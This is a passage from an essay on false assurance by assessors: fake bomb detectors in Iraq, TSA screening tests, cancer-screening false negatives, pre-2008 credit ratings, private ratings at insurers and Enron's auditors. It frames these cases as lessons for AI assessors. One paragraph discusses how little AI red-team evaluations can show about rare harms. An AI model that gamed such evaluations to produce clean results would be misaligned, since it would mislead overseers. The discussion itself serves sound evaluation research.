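# False assurance by trusted assessors: past safety and security failures and their lessons for AI

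## What an all-clear does and when a false one causes harm

False assurance occurs when people rely on an all-clear that is wrong or goes beyond the evidence behind it. An all-clear is an assessor's report that a threat or defect is absent or acceptably small. Silence also counts as an all-clear wherever people expect a warning if something is wrong. An assessor is any person, firm, agency, instrument or AI system whose reports on danger others rely on, such as an auditor, a doctor, an intelligence service or a smoke alarm. Reliance means acting on an all-clear by dropping a precaution or never taking it. A precaution is a step that prevents or limits a loss, such as searching a car or keeping cash in reserve.

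An assessor's error causes harm when people rely on it. In the late 2000s Iraqi police used the ADE 651, a hand-held wand with a swivelling antenna that the British businessman James McCormick sold as an explosives detector. The government had bought more than 1,500 of them by November 2009. The Bulletin's *Iraqis' bomb detectors seen as all but useless* (2009) reports that guards normally used them "in place of physical inspections of vehicles". Sandia, an American national laboratory, had tested several devices of this kind and found none that beat chance. The South China Morning Post's *Jail for Briton who sold fake bomb detectors to Iraq* recounts that British Army officers later told a London court that truck bombs had passed through checkpoints using the wand and then killed civilians in Baghdad. The wand caused harm because guards who relied on it stopped searching vehicles. The argument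 that a purely defensive AI can do little harm therefore needs a closer look, because much of a defender's work is reporting that nothing is wrong.

### Why people rely on assessors they cannot check

Most people cannot test a bridge, read a scan or audit a bank. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) considers laypeople who have not made the inquiry that would settle a question, may lack the talent ever to make it, and may not understand the evidence if an expert explains it. He argues that they can still rationally believe the expert, because there can be good reasons to think that the expert has good reasons. Checking everything for themselves would leave them with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

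Those good reasons are about the expert. A driver who trusts the engineer who passed a bridge has evidence about the engineer but none about the bridge, so the driver cannot tell from that evidence whether the engineer is wrong. The driver may catch a few impostors by asking the right questions, but Hardwig concedes that these will be "only the more obvious ones". If the driver asks a second expert about the first, the driver must then trust the second. A hearer who takes a speaker's word is exposed to both lies and honest mistakes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* calls the vulnerability problem.

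### How an all-clear comes to be wrong

The miss rate is the share of real threats for which the assessor gives an all-clear. It can be high even when few of the assessor's reports are wrong, because it counts only the cases where there was a threat. If a guard checks a million harmless bags and one bag with a bomb, and lets them all through, only one of the 1,000,001 decisions is wrong, but the miss rate is 100 percent.

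An assessor can give a false all-clear without doing anything wrong. *False-negative results in screening programmes* (Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues, 2000) notes that no medical test is totally accurate, so a screening programme run exactly as designed will still send some sick people a reassuring letter. The rate of false all-clears can be hard to measure. In British pilots of a stool test for bowel cancer, between 30 and 50 percent of all cancers in the screened population were found between screening rounds, but that figure includes both tumours the test missed and tumours that grew afterwards.

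Negligence is a failure to do the work that the all-clear implies. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. One investigator set off a metal detector, but the screeners who stopped him did not find the fake bomb taped to his back. John Roth, the inspector general whose office ran the tests, told Congress that audits kept finding human error, "often a simple failure to follow protocol". Roth (2015) also said that these errors happen during long hours of tedious work that needs constant vigilance.

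An assessor with captured judgment looks at the evidence but has a stake in reading it favourably. For years, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) let its local staff run covert tests of its screeners at their own airports. When outside contractors took over the testing at forty airports, screeners did worse, and TSA officials concluded that the earlier pass rates had probably been too high. One explanation Zenko offers in *How Not to Red Team* is that testers who share a profession with the screeners may want them to succeed and unintentionally give themselves away.

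A false all-clear can be a lie, told without making any assessment. James McCormick's fake bomb detector was based on a novelty golf-ball finder, and a London court convicted him of fraud in 2013.

Finally, a competent and sincere assessor can pass on a falsehood because someone has corrupted the evidence channel, the route by which facts reach the assessor. For example, a manager might accurately report the contents of a forged bank letter. TSA headquarters was in a similar position. Local screeners could recognise some of the role players, and Zenko suspects that testers sometimes tipped off people they knew, so an official who added up the results accurately would still have reported a figure that was too good.

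These five look identical to the person who receives the all-clear, but they call for different remedies. Training helps a careless screener but does nothing to stop a fraud, and a second honest reader of the forged letter will repeat the first one's mistake.

### The expected cost of relying on an assessor

A small example shows when people are worse off with an assessor than without one. Suppose a threat has a 0.10 probability of striking and would cost an unprepared person 100. A precaution costs 4 and fully prevents the loss. Without an assessor, going unprotected costs 10 on average (0.10 × 100), so a sensible person takes the precaution every time and pays 4.

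Now add an assessor who never raises a false alarm and who charges nothing. The person takes the precaution after a warning and drops it after an all-clear. Write *m* for the miss rate. With probability 0.10*m* a threat arrives and the assessor misses it, at a cost of 100. With probability 0.10(1 − *m*) a threat arrives, the assessor warns, and the person pays 4. In all other cases the cost is nothing. The expected cost is therefore

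10*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*).

At a miss rate of 0.05 this comes to 0.88, well below the 4 without the assessor. At 0.60 it comes to 6.16, and the person would have done better without the assessor. The two arrangements are equal when 10*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*) = 4, which gives *m* = 0.375.

The calculation is a special case of the cost-loss model that meteorologists use to value forecasts. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) sets out the model in full, and its general condition for a forecast to beat constant protection gives the same 0.375 with these numbers. The model also shows that a false all-clear makes people worse off than having no assessor only if they would otherwise have protected themselves. If the precaution cost 12 instead of 4, a person without an assessor would go unprotected, because the precaution would cost more than the expected loss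 of 10. An assessor who caught even one threat in a hundred would then be an improvement.

If the wand points at random at one vehicle in ten, it misses 90 percent of bombs and points at 10 percent of harmless vehicles. With the example's numbers, a person who took the precaution only when the wand pointed would lose 9.4 on average, more than twice as much as someone who always took the precaution.

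### Whether people do drop their precautions

The example supposes that everyone relies fully on every all-clear. Researchers can check this in medical screening by asking patients what they did after a negative result. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018) interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who learned they had bowel cancer within about two years of a negative test (*The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*). They had taken the result as "an all clear". Most did not suspect cancer when symptoms came, and many did not think of the test. Some of those who did think of it played their symptoms down and said the result had contributed to their delay in seeing a doctor, usually along with other things such as a family holiday. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’* reviewed mostly qualitative studies of people whose symptoms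 had turned out not to be cancer. It also found later delays in seeing a doctor, and a false sense of security that lasted for years in some women with benign breast disease.

Trials suggest a smaller effect than the interviews do. In *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) found nine trials that compared people with negative results to people who had not been screened. Across 55 measures of worry, perceived risk, health and habits such as smoking and diet, the differences were mostly small and few were statistically significant. These findings conflict with the interviews less than they seem to. The interviews covered only people for whom things had gone wrong, and they were explaining their conduct afterwards. The trials had comparison groups but a high risk of bias, and they measured outcomes such as smoking, not whether someone with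 blood in the stool waits three months to see a doctor. A negative result probably changes little for most people and much more for the few who later have a reason to worry. If only a fraction of people rely on an all-clear, a false one does proportionally less harm.

Reliance can also come from procedure, as it did at the Iraqi checkpoints, regardless of how any one person felt. A Baghdad shopper who knew the wand was useless still had no way to search the next truck.

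### Believed and actual miss rates

A high miss rate alone does not explain the loss in the worked example, because a person who knew the rate could respond to it. Take 1,000 occasions. On 100 of them there is a threat and on 900 there is none. An assessor with a miss rate of 0.60 gives an all-clear for 60 of the threats and for all 900 harmless occasions, 960 in total. The chance of a threat after an all-clear is 60/960, or 0.0625. In general, by Bayes' rule,

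P(threat given all-clear) = 0.10*m* / (0.10*m* + 0.90).

The expected loss from going unprotected after an all-clear is 100 times this probability, and the loss from taking the precaution is 4, so keeping the precaution is better whenever the probability exceeds 0.04. Setting the probability equal to 0.04 and solving for *m* gives 0.375 again.

| Miss rate | Expected cost if one relies on the all-clear | Chance of a threat after an all-clear | Best response to an all-clear |
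|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.0055 | Drop the precaution |
| 0.375 | 4.00 | 0.04 | Either |
| 0.60 | 6.16 | 0.0625 | Keep the precaution |
| 1.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 | Keep the precaution |

Someone who knows the miss rate therefore never pays more than 4 on average. If the assessor is poor, they ignore the all-clear and are no worse off than without an assessor. But someone who believes the miss rate is 0.05 when it is 0.60 expects to pay 0.88 and pays 6.16 on average. In this model, the harm comes entirely from underestimating the miss rate. A person who wrongly distrusts an excellent assessor wastes money on precautions but still pays only 4.

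The all-clear at a miss rate of 0.60 is also evidence, since it lowers the chance of a threat from 0.10 to 0.0625. Hardwig argues that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's. That can be true here of belief, because a person who gives the report its proper weight ends up with a more accurate estimate, but it does not follow that they should drop the precaution.

### Why rare threats hide a high miss rate

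Experience closes the gap very slowly when threats are rare. Suppose the 0.10 in the example is the yearly chance of a threat, and an assessor has given ten all-clears in ten years with no loss following. This can only have happened because no threat came. The chance of ten such years is 0.9 to the tenth power, about 35 percent, whether the assessor would catch every threat or none, so the record contains no information about the miss rate.

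Rarer and larger threats make this worse. With a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of 10,000, the expected loss without protection is still 10 and the break-even miss rate is still about 0.40. But a worthless assessor who always gives the all-clear has a 98 percent chance of being right for twenty years running. Most people don't stay that long in a job where they would have to judge the assessor.

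*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* gives a rule of thumb from medical statistics that helps estimate how much experience would be enough. If none of *n* patients has suffered some event, one can be 95 percent confident that its chance is at most 3/*n*. For a miss rate, *n* has to count the real threats the assessor has faced. Being 95 percent confident that the rate is at most 0.375 therefore requires about eight threats, all caught, which would take eighty years at one threat every ten years.

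Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the same difficulty for safety tests in which evaluators send an AI model hostile prompts and count the harmful answers. Suppose a model's harm rate is either 1 in 100 or half that. If 520 prompts produce no harmful answer, the odds shift towards the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If the higher rate is instead 1 in 1,000, the factor is 1.3, and at 1 in 100,000 the same result barely shifts the odds. A clean result is still strong evidence when the harm is common, so Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless.

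A planted test avoids the wait by placing a known threat before the assessor to see whether it is reported. American airports screened about 1.8 million passengers a day, according to *Transportation Security* (Roth, 2015), and hardly any of them can have been carrying a bomb, so ordinary operation revealed little about what screeners would miss. In the planted tests, screeners missed 67 of 70 items. The sample is small, and mock weapons are only a stand-in for what an attacker would bring, but no plausible correction would make that failure rate acceptable. When the inspectors repeated the exercise two years later, the failure rate was still "in the ballpark" of 80 percent, according to an ABC News source cited by Fortune (2017). The tests run by local staff show a limit of the method. If assessors can recognise a planted test, the result does not show how well they would detect a real threat.

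People may keep trusting a faulty check even after its misses come to light. Bombs were common in Baghdad, but defenders of the fake bomb-detecting wand blamed its errors on the operator, who supposedly had to be rested and have a steady pulse, so no failure could count against the device. McCormick, who sold the wands, told the court, "I never had any negative results from customers", according to the Los Angeles Times' *British man gets 10 years in jail for selling fake bomb detectors* (2013). Iraqi security officials were still justifying the wands nearly two years after he went to prison, according to Al-Monitor's *Fake bomb detectors still endanger Iraqis* (2015).

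### Why constant warning is no remedy

Warning more often can reduce missed threats, but it can also cause more false alarms, each of which makes someone pay for an unnecessary precaution. Let *F* be the share of harmless occasions on which the assessor warns. The expected cost in the example becomes 0.4 + 9.6*m* + 3.6*F*. An assessor who always warns has *m* = 0 and *F* = 1, for a total of 4, the same as with no assessor. False alarms also lower the break-even miss rate, from 0.375 at *F* = 0 to about 0.28 at *F* = 0.25.

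This assumes that people keep heeding the warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith (2004) altered the cost-loss model so that compliance falls as false alarms become more common, which makes true warnings less valuable too. They suspect that people stop heeding warnings too early. The villagers in the fable would not tolerate a false-alarm rate of around 67 percent, though a rate as high as 90 percent might have been worth tolerating to protect the sheep.

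The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on which losses people most want to avoid. Stephenson shows that as an event becomes rarer, the average loss depends less on catching it and more on avoiding false alarms, so an assessor judged by average loss has good reason to stay quiet. Avoiding large losses can justify more false alarms. In his example of a hazard that strikes on one day in thirty, the average loss is lowest when the system warns on 8 percent of harmless days, but the best rate for someone who wants above all to avoid a ruinous month is 23 percent.

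## Triple-A credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an agency's grade for how likely a borrower is to repay, and the top grade, triple-A, signals that lending is safe. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominate the business. For most of their history they mainly graded the bonds of single borrowers such as companies. In the decade before 2008 they also gave triple-A to tens of thousands of securities built out of home loans and other debts. The grade led investors to study those loans less, and keep less capital in reserve against them, than they might have otherwise.

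*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates of ten-year default rates for corporate bonds, based on historical data. The rate is 0.19 percent for triple-A bonds and 7.26 percent for triple-B-minus, the lowest "investment grade" rating. The agencies describe their ratings as a ranking and do not promise a particular default rate. But they rated mortgage securities on the same scale as corporate bonds, and many buyers assumed that the same rating meant the same risk.

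### How banks turned home loans into triple-A securities

A bank bought thousands of mortgages from lenders and moved them into a separate legal entity that owned nothing else. The entity sold securities to investors and paid them from the homeowners' monthly payments. The bank divided the securities into tranches, classes that absorb losses in a fixed order, which made the senior securities safer than the average loan. The junior tranche loses money first, and the senior tranche loses nothing until the tranches below it are worthless. A rating agency then used a model to estimate how often losses would reach each tranche. Banks designed the deals around those models, and typically 70 to 85 percent of a deal was rated triple-A.

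Coval and colleagues explain the method with two bonds. Each pays $1 or, with a probability of 10 percent, nothing. A bank pools them and sells two $1 claims on the pool. The junior claim fails if either bond defaults, and the senior claim fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior claim fails 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of the time. If the bonds always default together, it fails 10 percent of the time, and the pooling has achieved nothing. In between, the result depends on the default correlation *ρ*, which here runs from 0 for independent bonds to 1 for bonds that always default together:

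P(senior claim fails) = 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*.

| Default correlation | Chance that the senior claim fails |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% |

Each bond's own risk is 10 percent in every row, so an agency could be exactly right about every loan in a pool and still be wrong about the senior tranche by a factor of ten. Rating a company's bond had never required an estimate of how likely defaults were to happen together, because the agency could judge each company separately.

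### How repackaging enlarged the error

Banks also pooled tranches from earlier deals and cut the new pool into tranches again. Any pool of debts cut into tranches is called a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. CDOs backed by other structured securities made up 2.6 percent of all CDOs by value in 1998 and 55 percent in 2006.

Suppose a bank extends the two-bond example by putting the senior claims from two such pools into a third pool and splitting that in two. If all four bonds are independent, the new senior claim fails 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent of the time. If each bond's true chance of default is 20 percent rather than the estimated 10, the first-round senior claim fails 4 percent of the time, four times the estimate, and the second-round claim fails 0.16 percent of the time, sixteen times the estimate. If the 10 percent estimate is right but all four bonds default together, the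 second-round claim fails 10 percent of the time, a thousand times as often as the bank told its buyers.

In practice, banks often repackaged the riskier middle tranches. Coval and colleagues simulated this with 40 pools of 100 bonds each. They assumed that each bond had a 5 percent probability of defaulting within five years, graded every tranche on that basis, and then raised that probability to see which grades still held. The table omits the plus and minus signs from the grades.

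| Tranche | Grade at 5% | Grade at 7.5% | Grade at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior, from the original bonds | AAA | AAA | A |
| Middle, from the original bonds | BBB | B | CCC |
| Senior, from repackaged middle tranches | AAA | AAA | AAA |
| Middle, from repackaged middle tranches | AAA | BBB | Below the scale |

At 10 percent, the repackaged middle tranche, which had started as triple-A, lost half its expected payoff. The senior tranche made from the original bonds lost only about 0.01 percent, although its rating also fell. Two securities with the same triple-A rating could therefore differ enormously in how much expected payoff they would lose from a modest mistake.

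The simulation understated the risk in one respect, because it treated defaults in different pools as unrelated. Real pools shared an exposure to American house prices. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) examined the contents of 534 CDOs made from other structured securities and issued between 2005 and 2007. On average, about 70 percent of a CDO's assets were tied to housing and about three-quarters dated from 2005 and 2006, so its roughly 150 securities were less diversified than their number suggested.

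### How many triple-A ratings failed

By mid-2007, about 37,000 structured securities in the United States had a triple-A rating. Worldwide, roughly 60 percent of structured products were rated triple-A, compared with less than 1 percent of corporate bonds. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created, reported in 2011 that Moody's alone had given triple-A ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006.

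Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded from 2007 through 22 September 2008. Nearly a third of them had been triple-A. The total adds 6,801 tranches from 2007 to 29,545 from 2008, so a tranche that Moody's downgraded in both years appears twice. The share of all tranches that were downgraded is less clear because the paper gives both 112,000 and 443,000 as the number outstanding in January 2008. The share for 2008 would be 26 percent using the first figure or 7 percent using the second.

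The size of the downgrades, more than their number, shows that many of Moody's structured ratings had been far too high from the start. Downgraded structured securities fell by an average of 4.7 notches in 2007 and 5.6 in 2008, where a notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from A to A-minus. In 2002, a bad year for American companies, Moody's downgraded about 30 percent of corporate bonds, but made only moderate corrections, averaging 1.8 notches.

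Some downgraded senior tranches could still pay in full, since a downgrade is not a default. Repackaged tranches did much worse. Of 30 triple-A tranches in CDOs that the investment bank Merrill Lynch underwrote in 2007, 27 fell to "junk" (below investment grade).

### Why the ratings were wrong

The best-supported explanation for the mistaken ratings is that the agencies' models were wrong. In March 2007 the investment firm First Pacific Advisors asked Fitch on a conference call what drove its ratings of subprime securities, which are built from loans to borrowers with poor credit. Fitch named borrowers' credit scores and steadily rising house prices. It said its model would start to break down if prices stayed flat for a long time, and would break down completely if they fell by 1 or 2 percent a year for a long time. In the second case, the damage might reach the double-A or triple-A tranches.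 S&P's model for CDOs of corporate debt had a similar weakness, because it treated defaults in different industries as unrelated. Analysts at Wachovia Securities called that assumption "outdated and implausible" in 2005.

The agencies also had little data. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, so most of the loans had existed only while house prices were rising. Their good repayment record could not show what would happen when prices fell.

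The agencies also used a client-pays model, in which the banks that issued the securities chose who would rate them and paid for the ratings. In 2006 Moody's earned 44 percent of its revenue from structured finance, more than from corporate bonds. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations concluded in its 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, that rating risky mortgage securities accurately was against both large agencies' short-term financial interest. An analyst at one of the agencies wrote to a colleague in April 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it", and complained that the firm's model missed half of the risk.

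Fees cannot be the whole explanation, because companies also pay for ratings of their own bonds, and those ratings held up much better. In 2005, a committee of central banks used a related argument to conclude that the conflict of interest was no worse in structured finance. But a bank could redesign a security to suit a rating model far more easily than a company could redesign itself. A few banks also brought the agencies a great many deals, so losing one client could cost an agency far more than a single fee.

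That bargaining power let issuers shop for ratings by approaching several agencies and hiring the most lenient. Benmelech and Dlugosz tested for this by comparing tranches with one rating to tranches with two or three. After controlling for the type and age of the security, they found that single-rated tranches were about 6 percentage points more likely to be downgraded by January 2008. Among triple-A tranches, the gap was about 14 points in one comparison. They treat this as only suggestive, because more than 80 percent of the tranches had two or three ratings. By their figures, single-rated tranches made up 238 of the 4,938 that were downgraded. The test can also miss some of the pressure on agencies, since an issuer that only threatens to drop one of its two agencies may get lenient ratings from both.

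A second rating was a weak check. S&P and Fitch gave the same initial grade to 81 percent of the tranches they both rated. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found in *Rating Shopping or Catering?* that investors paid extra for CDO tranches rated triple-A by both Moody's and S&P, yet these defaulted more often than tranches with a triple-A from only one of the two. This fits poorly with simple rating shopping and better with catering, in which agencies loosen their standards to match a competitor's. It was a common-cause failure, in which the checks failed together because the agencies used similar models and competed for the same clients.

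The Commission and the Senate subcommittee both blamed the pursuit of market share and found that the agencies had spent too little on staff despite record profits. The strain was greatest in surveillance, the work of keeping old ratings up to date. New structured tranches rose from about 9,400 a year in 2000 to 47,000 in 2006, and each tranche needed monitoring for years. The subcommittee found that when the agencies improved their models, they often failed to re-evaluate the securities they had already rated.

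Shared model errors best explain the scale of the failure, since all three agencies made similar mistakes about the same housing market. Their incentives better explain why they did so little to look for those mistakes. These causes are hard to separate because a bank would naturally take its business to the agency with the most lenient model.

### The agencies' defence

The agencies argued that ratings are opinions about the future and that few people foresaw a national fall in house prices. The second point is persuasive. Regulators accepted the ratings, and banks that created the securities kept many of them. Citigroup wrote down $34.1 billion on CDOs of this kind and Merrill Lynch $26.1 billion, which suggests that much of Wall Street was fooled too.

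An agency needed to ask what a fall in house prices would do, as First Pacific did on the telephone, but it did not need to predict one. If a fall would make a security default, a triple-A rating on the historical scale implied that the chance of such a fall within ten years was about 0.2 percent. Nobody had enough evidence to be that confident. According to the subcommittee, analysts at Moody's and S&P also knew of lax lending, mortgage fraud and unsustainable house prices in the years before the crisis.

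The claim that ratings are opinions was mainly a legal defence, and agencies still print it on their work. In the small print of a June 2026 publication, the agency KBRA describes its ratings as "statements of opinion and not statements of fact". When the Justice Department sued S&P in 2013, the company argued that its public promises of objectivity were too vague for investors to rely on. That argument is awkward for a firm whose product is useful only if people rely on it, and even harder to defend when the law requires investors to use that product.

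### How regulation made everyone rely on the same ratings

Ratings helped determine how much capital banks, insurers and brokers had to hold, and which investments many pension and money market funds could buy. According to Coval and colleagues, international guidelines let banks hold half as much capital against triple-A securities as against other investment-grade ones. A fund that could not legally buy risky company loans could buy the triple-A tranche of a pool of those same loans. The rules therefore created demand for the grade itself, regardless of the underlying assets. Benmelech and Dlugosz caution that one set of these rules, Basel II, probably mattered less than critics say, because American banks did not yet have to follow it in mid-2008.

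Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?*, criticised the rating agencies' dependence on regulation. He argued that agencies were really selling a regulatory licence, so one with a poor record could keep its customers if the law required a rating. This challenged the usual view that a rating agency, as a gatekeeper that lends its reputation to vouch for a client, would be careful because investors would abandon a careless one.

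The rules also tied investors to the same few agencies, which used similar models, so one mistake led banks, funds and insurers to hold too little capital against the same securities at the same time. If investors had done their own research, some would have been too optimistic about housing and others too cautious, and the cautious ones could have bought when prices fell. By February 2009 financial institutions worldwide had written down $520 billion, of which $218 billion came from CDOs made of other structured securities. The largest losses on these CDOs included $33.2 billion at the American insurer AIG and $21.9 billion at the Swiss bank UBS.

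The securities also failed at a bad time. Ratings measure how likely a security is to fail, but not whether it will fail in a recession. Pooling thousands of loans averages out individual misfortunes such as divorce or illness. The risk left in a senior tranche is mostly that of a disaster that hits everyone, and many institutions had in effect insured one another against that same disaster.

### Why the downgrades did damage themselves

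In mid-2007 Moody's and S&P began to downgrade mortgage securities, first by the hundred and then by the thousand. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* says that, perhaps more than any other single event, these mass downgrades were "the immediate trigger for the financial crisis". The new ratings were more accurate than the old ones, but the downgrades did damage because so many rules and contracts depended on the ratings.

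Suppose a bank holds $10 billion of triple-A tranches and the rules require capital of 4 percent, or $400 million. If an agency downgrades the tranches to a lower investment grade and the requirement doubles, the bank needs $800 million, even if every homeowner is still paying their mortgage. It must raise $400 million or sell half the tranches. Funds that may not hold anything below investment grade have to sell any tranches downgraded to junk. With many sellers and few buyers, prices drop, and other holders must report losses on securities they did not want to sell. Those losses reduce their capital and can force further sales.

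The mortgage losses would have happened anyway, but gradual downgrades from 2005 onwards would probably have reduced the harm, because fewer institutions would have bought the securities and existing holders would have had time to raise capital. When an assessor is late to correct a false assurance, everyone who relied on it has to take precautions at the same time, when they are hardest to take.

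### The settlements and the Dodd-Frank Act

S&P agreed in February 2015 to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, nineteen states and the District of Columbia. It admitted no violation of law, but it acknowledged in an agreed statement of facts that its decisions about updating its CDO model had depended partly on how an update would affect business with clients. This is stronger evidence about incentives than the analysts' emails, because it concerns how the company ran the model. Moody's settled similar claims for about $864 million in January 2017.

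Congress had already responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Act required federal agencies to replace credit ratings in their rules with other measures of risk. It created an office within the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to inspect the rating agencies and made it easier for investors to sue them. One provision exposed rating agencies to liability as experts when an issuer printed their ratings in an offering document. The rating agencies refused to let issuers print them, which threatened to halt new sales of asset-backed securities, so the SEC suspended its requirement that issuers disclose the ratings.

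The Act did not change who pays for ratings. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which a neutral body would assign a rating agency to each deal, but the SEC did not adopt one. Partnoy (2017), in *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?*, argues that the reforms failed to fix the problem. The order to remove ratings applied only to federal rules, and state regulators, who supervise American insurers, still use ratings to set insurers' capital requirements.

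### Private ratings bought by insurers

An American life insurer with a $100 million bond rated triple-B must set aside about $1.5 million of capital, and more than twice that if the bond is rated one notch below investment grade. Insurers increasingly use private letter ratings for such investments, which an agency shows to whoever pays for them but does not publish. The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* reports that life insurers held about $481 billion of privately rated assets at the end of 2025, or about 12 percent of their rated credit portfolio, up from less than 2 percent in 2018.

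In *Market Knows Best*, Drexler and Polacek (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compared how bonds with private and public ratings later performed. Among investment-grade bonds, 0.43 percent of those with private ratings defaulted each year, compared with 0.09 percent of those with public ratings. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample contains only 64 defaults among privately rated bonds. Drexler and Polacek estimate that private investment-grade ratings are inflated by about three notches. Insurers that faced larger increases in capital requirements under a 2017 proposal also turned to private ratings more than others did, which suggests that saving capital was a motive.

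In these purchases the investor pays for the rating. Earlier research had found that agencies paid by investors were more cautious than those paid by issuers, and a field experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat directly tested changing who pays. But such a change helps only if the new payer wants an accurate rating, and an insurer whose capital requirement falls with a better grade wants a high rating as much as any issuer does.

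Drexler and Polacek also found that private ratings did not mislead insurers. Insurers demanded an extra 1.26 percentage points of yield on privately rated bonds, partly because such bonds are harder to sell. Once the economists controlled for yield, a private rating no longer predicted extra defaults. State capital rules make no similar adjustment for private ratings. This exposes policyholders, who depend on the insurer having enough capital and cannot see the rating.

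A separate study by Li, Oh and Ricciardi at Columbia Business School found that privately rated assets were about twice as likely to suffer a credit loss as publicly rated ones with the same grade. It estimated that accurate ratings would require insurers to hold about $4.5 billion more capital. Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), writing for KBRA, one of the main sellers of private ratings, object that the study counts accounting write-downs instead of defaults and ignores their size. They add that the capital shortfall, which they put at about $4 billion, is roughly 0.5 percent of the industry's total. They read the Columbia evidence as strongest for bonds below investment grade, the opposite of the pattern in the Chicago data.

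The capital gap looks small beside the losses of 2008, but the loss figures come from fairly calm years, and calm years also made subprime securities look safe. *BIS flags risk of inflated private loan credit ratings* (Harris and Healy, 2025) reports that the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has warned of both inflated private ratings and fire sales in a period of stress. ICLE's *Private Credit and Life-Insurer Solvency*, a think-tank paper that favours a more limited regulatory response, puts private credit at only about 6 percent of life insurers' general assets.

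The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates state insurance rules, tried a back-check, a second, independent measurement of something an assessor has already reported on. It compared its own staff's grades for 109 securities with the private ratings they later received. The private ratings averaged about three notches higher. The DESK's *Rules & Ratings* reports that the gap was wider at smaller agencies and that in 17 cases it was large enough to move a security from junk to investment grade. After the industry objected, the NAIC withdrew the report for further editing and, as of June 2026, had not published a new version.

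Since January 2026 state regulators and NAIC staff have had the power to challenge a rating they consider unreasonable. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes further checks on ratings and valuations. Repackaging continues. In October 2026 Moody's warned about rated note feeders, which turn most of an insurer's stake in a private credit fund into rated debt and so reduce the capital the insurer must hold. Moody's considers the feeders' credit risk untested, according to *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny* (Rosanes, 2026).

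## The auditors of Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both received clean audit opinions year after year before collapsing, Enron in December 2001 and Wirecard in June 2020. An auditor reports on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of the year that has just ended. This should be easier to get right than a rating agency's prediction of whether a borrower will repay, because the auditor can check contracts and bank balances that already exist.

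### What an auditor says in an unqualified opinion

An unqualified opinion is an auditor's statement that a company's accounts present its finances fairly, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. An error is material if it is large enough to affect whether someone decides to hold the shares. The auditor claims "reasonable assurance", which is high but not complete confidence. Auditors test the company's controls and a sample of its transactions, and they ask banks and other outsiders to confirm what the company has told them.

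Professional standards require auditors to plan their work to have a reasonable chance of finding any fraud big enough to distort the accounts, but auditors do not guarantee that there is no fraud. They also do not say that the business is well run or that its shares are worth their price. Investors often assume the auditor's opinion covers more than it does, and most treat it as a pass mark and do not recheck the figures behind it.

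### How Enron kept debt off its balance sheet

A special purpose entity is a separate company or partnership that a business creates for one job, such as owning a power plant. A business that controls such an entity must consolidate it, which means adding the entity's debts and losses to its own accounts. American rules in the 1990s let a business leave the entity out if an independent investor controlled it and had put in equity worth at least 3 percent of its assets. That equity had to stay at risk, so the investor would lose it if the entity did badly. The entity could borrow the other 97 percent.

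*Congress and the Enron Scandal*, from the Levin Center, a university institute that studies congressional oversight, reports that by the time Enron went bankrupt, it had moved at least $27 billion, almost half its assets, to related entities.

One of them, Chewco, began with a partnership called JEDI, which Enron owned equally with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. Because Enron did not control JEDI, it left JEDI's debts out of its accounts. In 1997 CalPERS agreed to sell its half for $383 million. Enron needed an independent buyer to keep JEDI off its balance sheet, so its finance staff created Chewco to buy the stake. The Powers Report, commissioned by Enron's board in 2001, traced where Chewco got the money for the purchase.

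| Source of Chewco's funds | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan from Barclays, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
| Advance from JEDI, the partnership Chewco was buying into | $132 million |
| Equity, supposedly from independent investors | $11.5 million |

The equity was almost exactly 3 percent of the total. But Michael Kopper, an Enron employee, supplied only about $125,000 of it, and Barclays lent nearly all the rest. Barclays wanted security for that loan, so Chewco's backers set aside $6.6 million in cash for the bank, using money from JEDI. That $6.6 million of the equity was never at risk, and without it the equity was $4.9 million, or about 1.3 percent of the total. Because Kopper controlled Chewco, it also failed the requirement for independent control.

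Enron finally consolidated Chewco and JEDI in November 2001. Doing so erased $405 million of the profit it had reported for 1997 to 2000 and added $628 million to the debt it had reported for the end of 2000.

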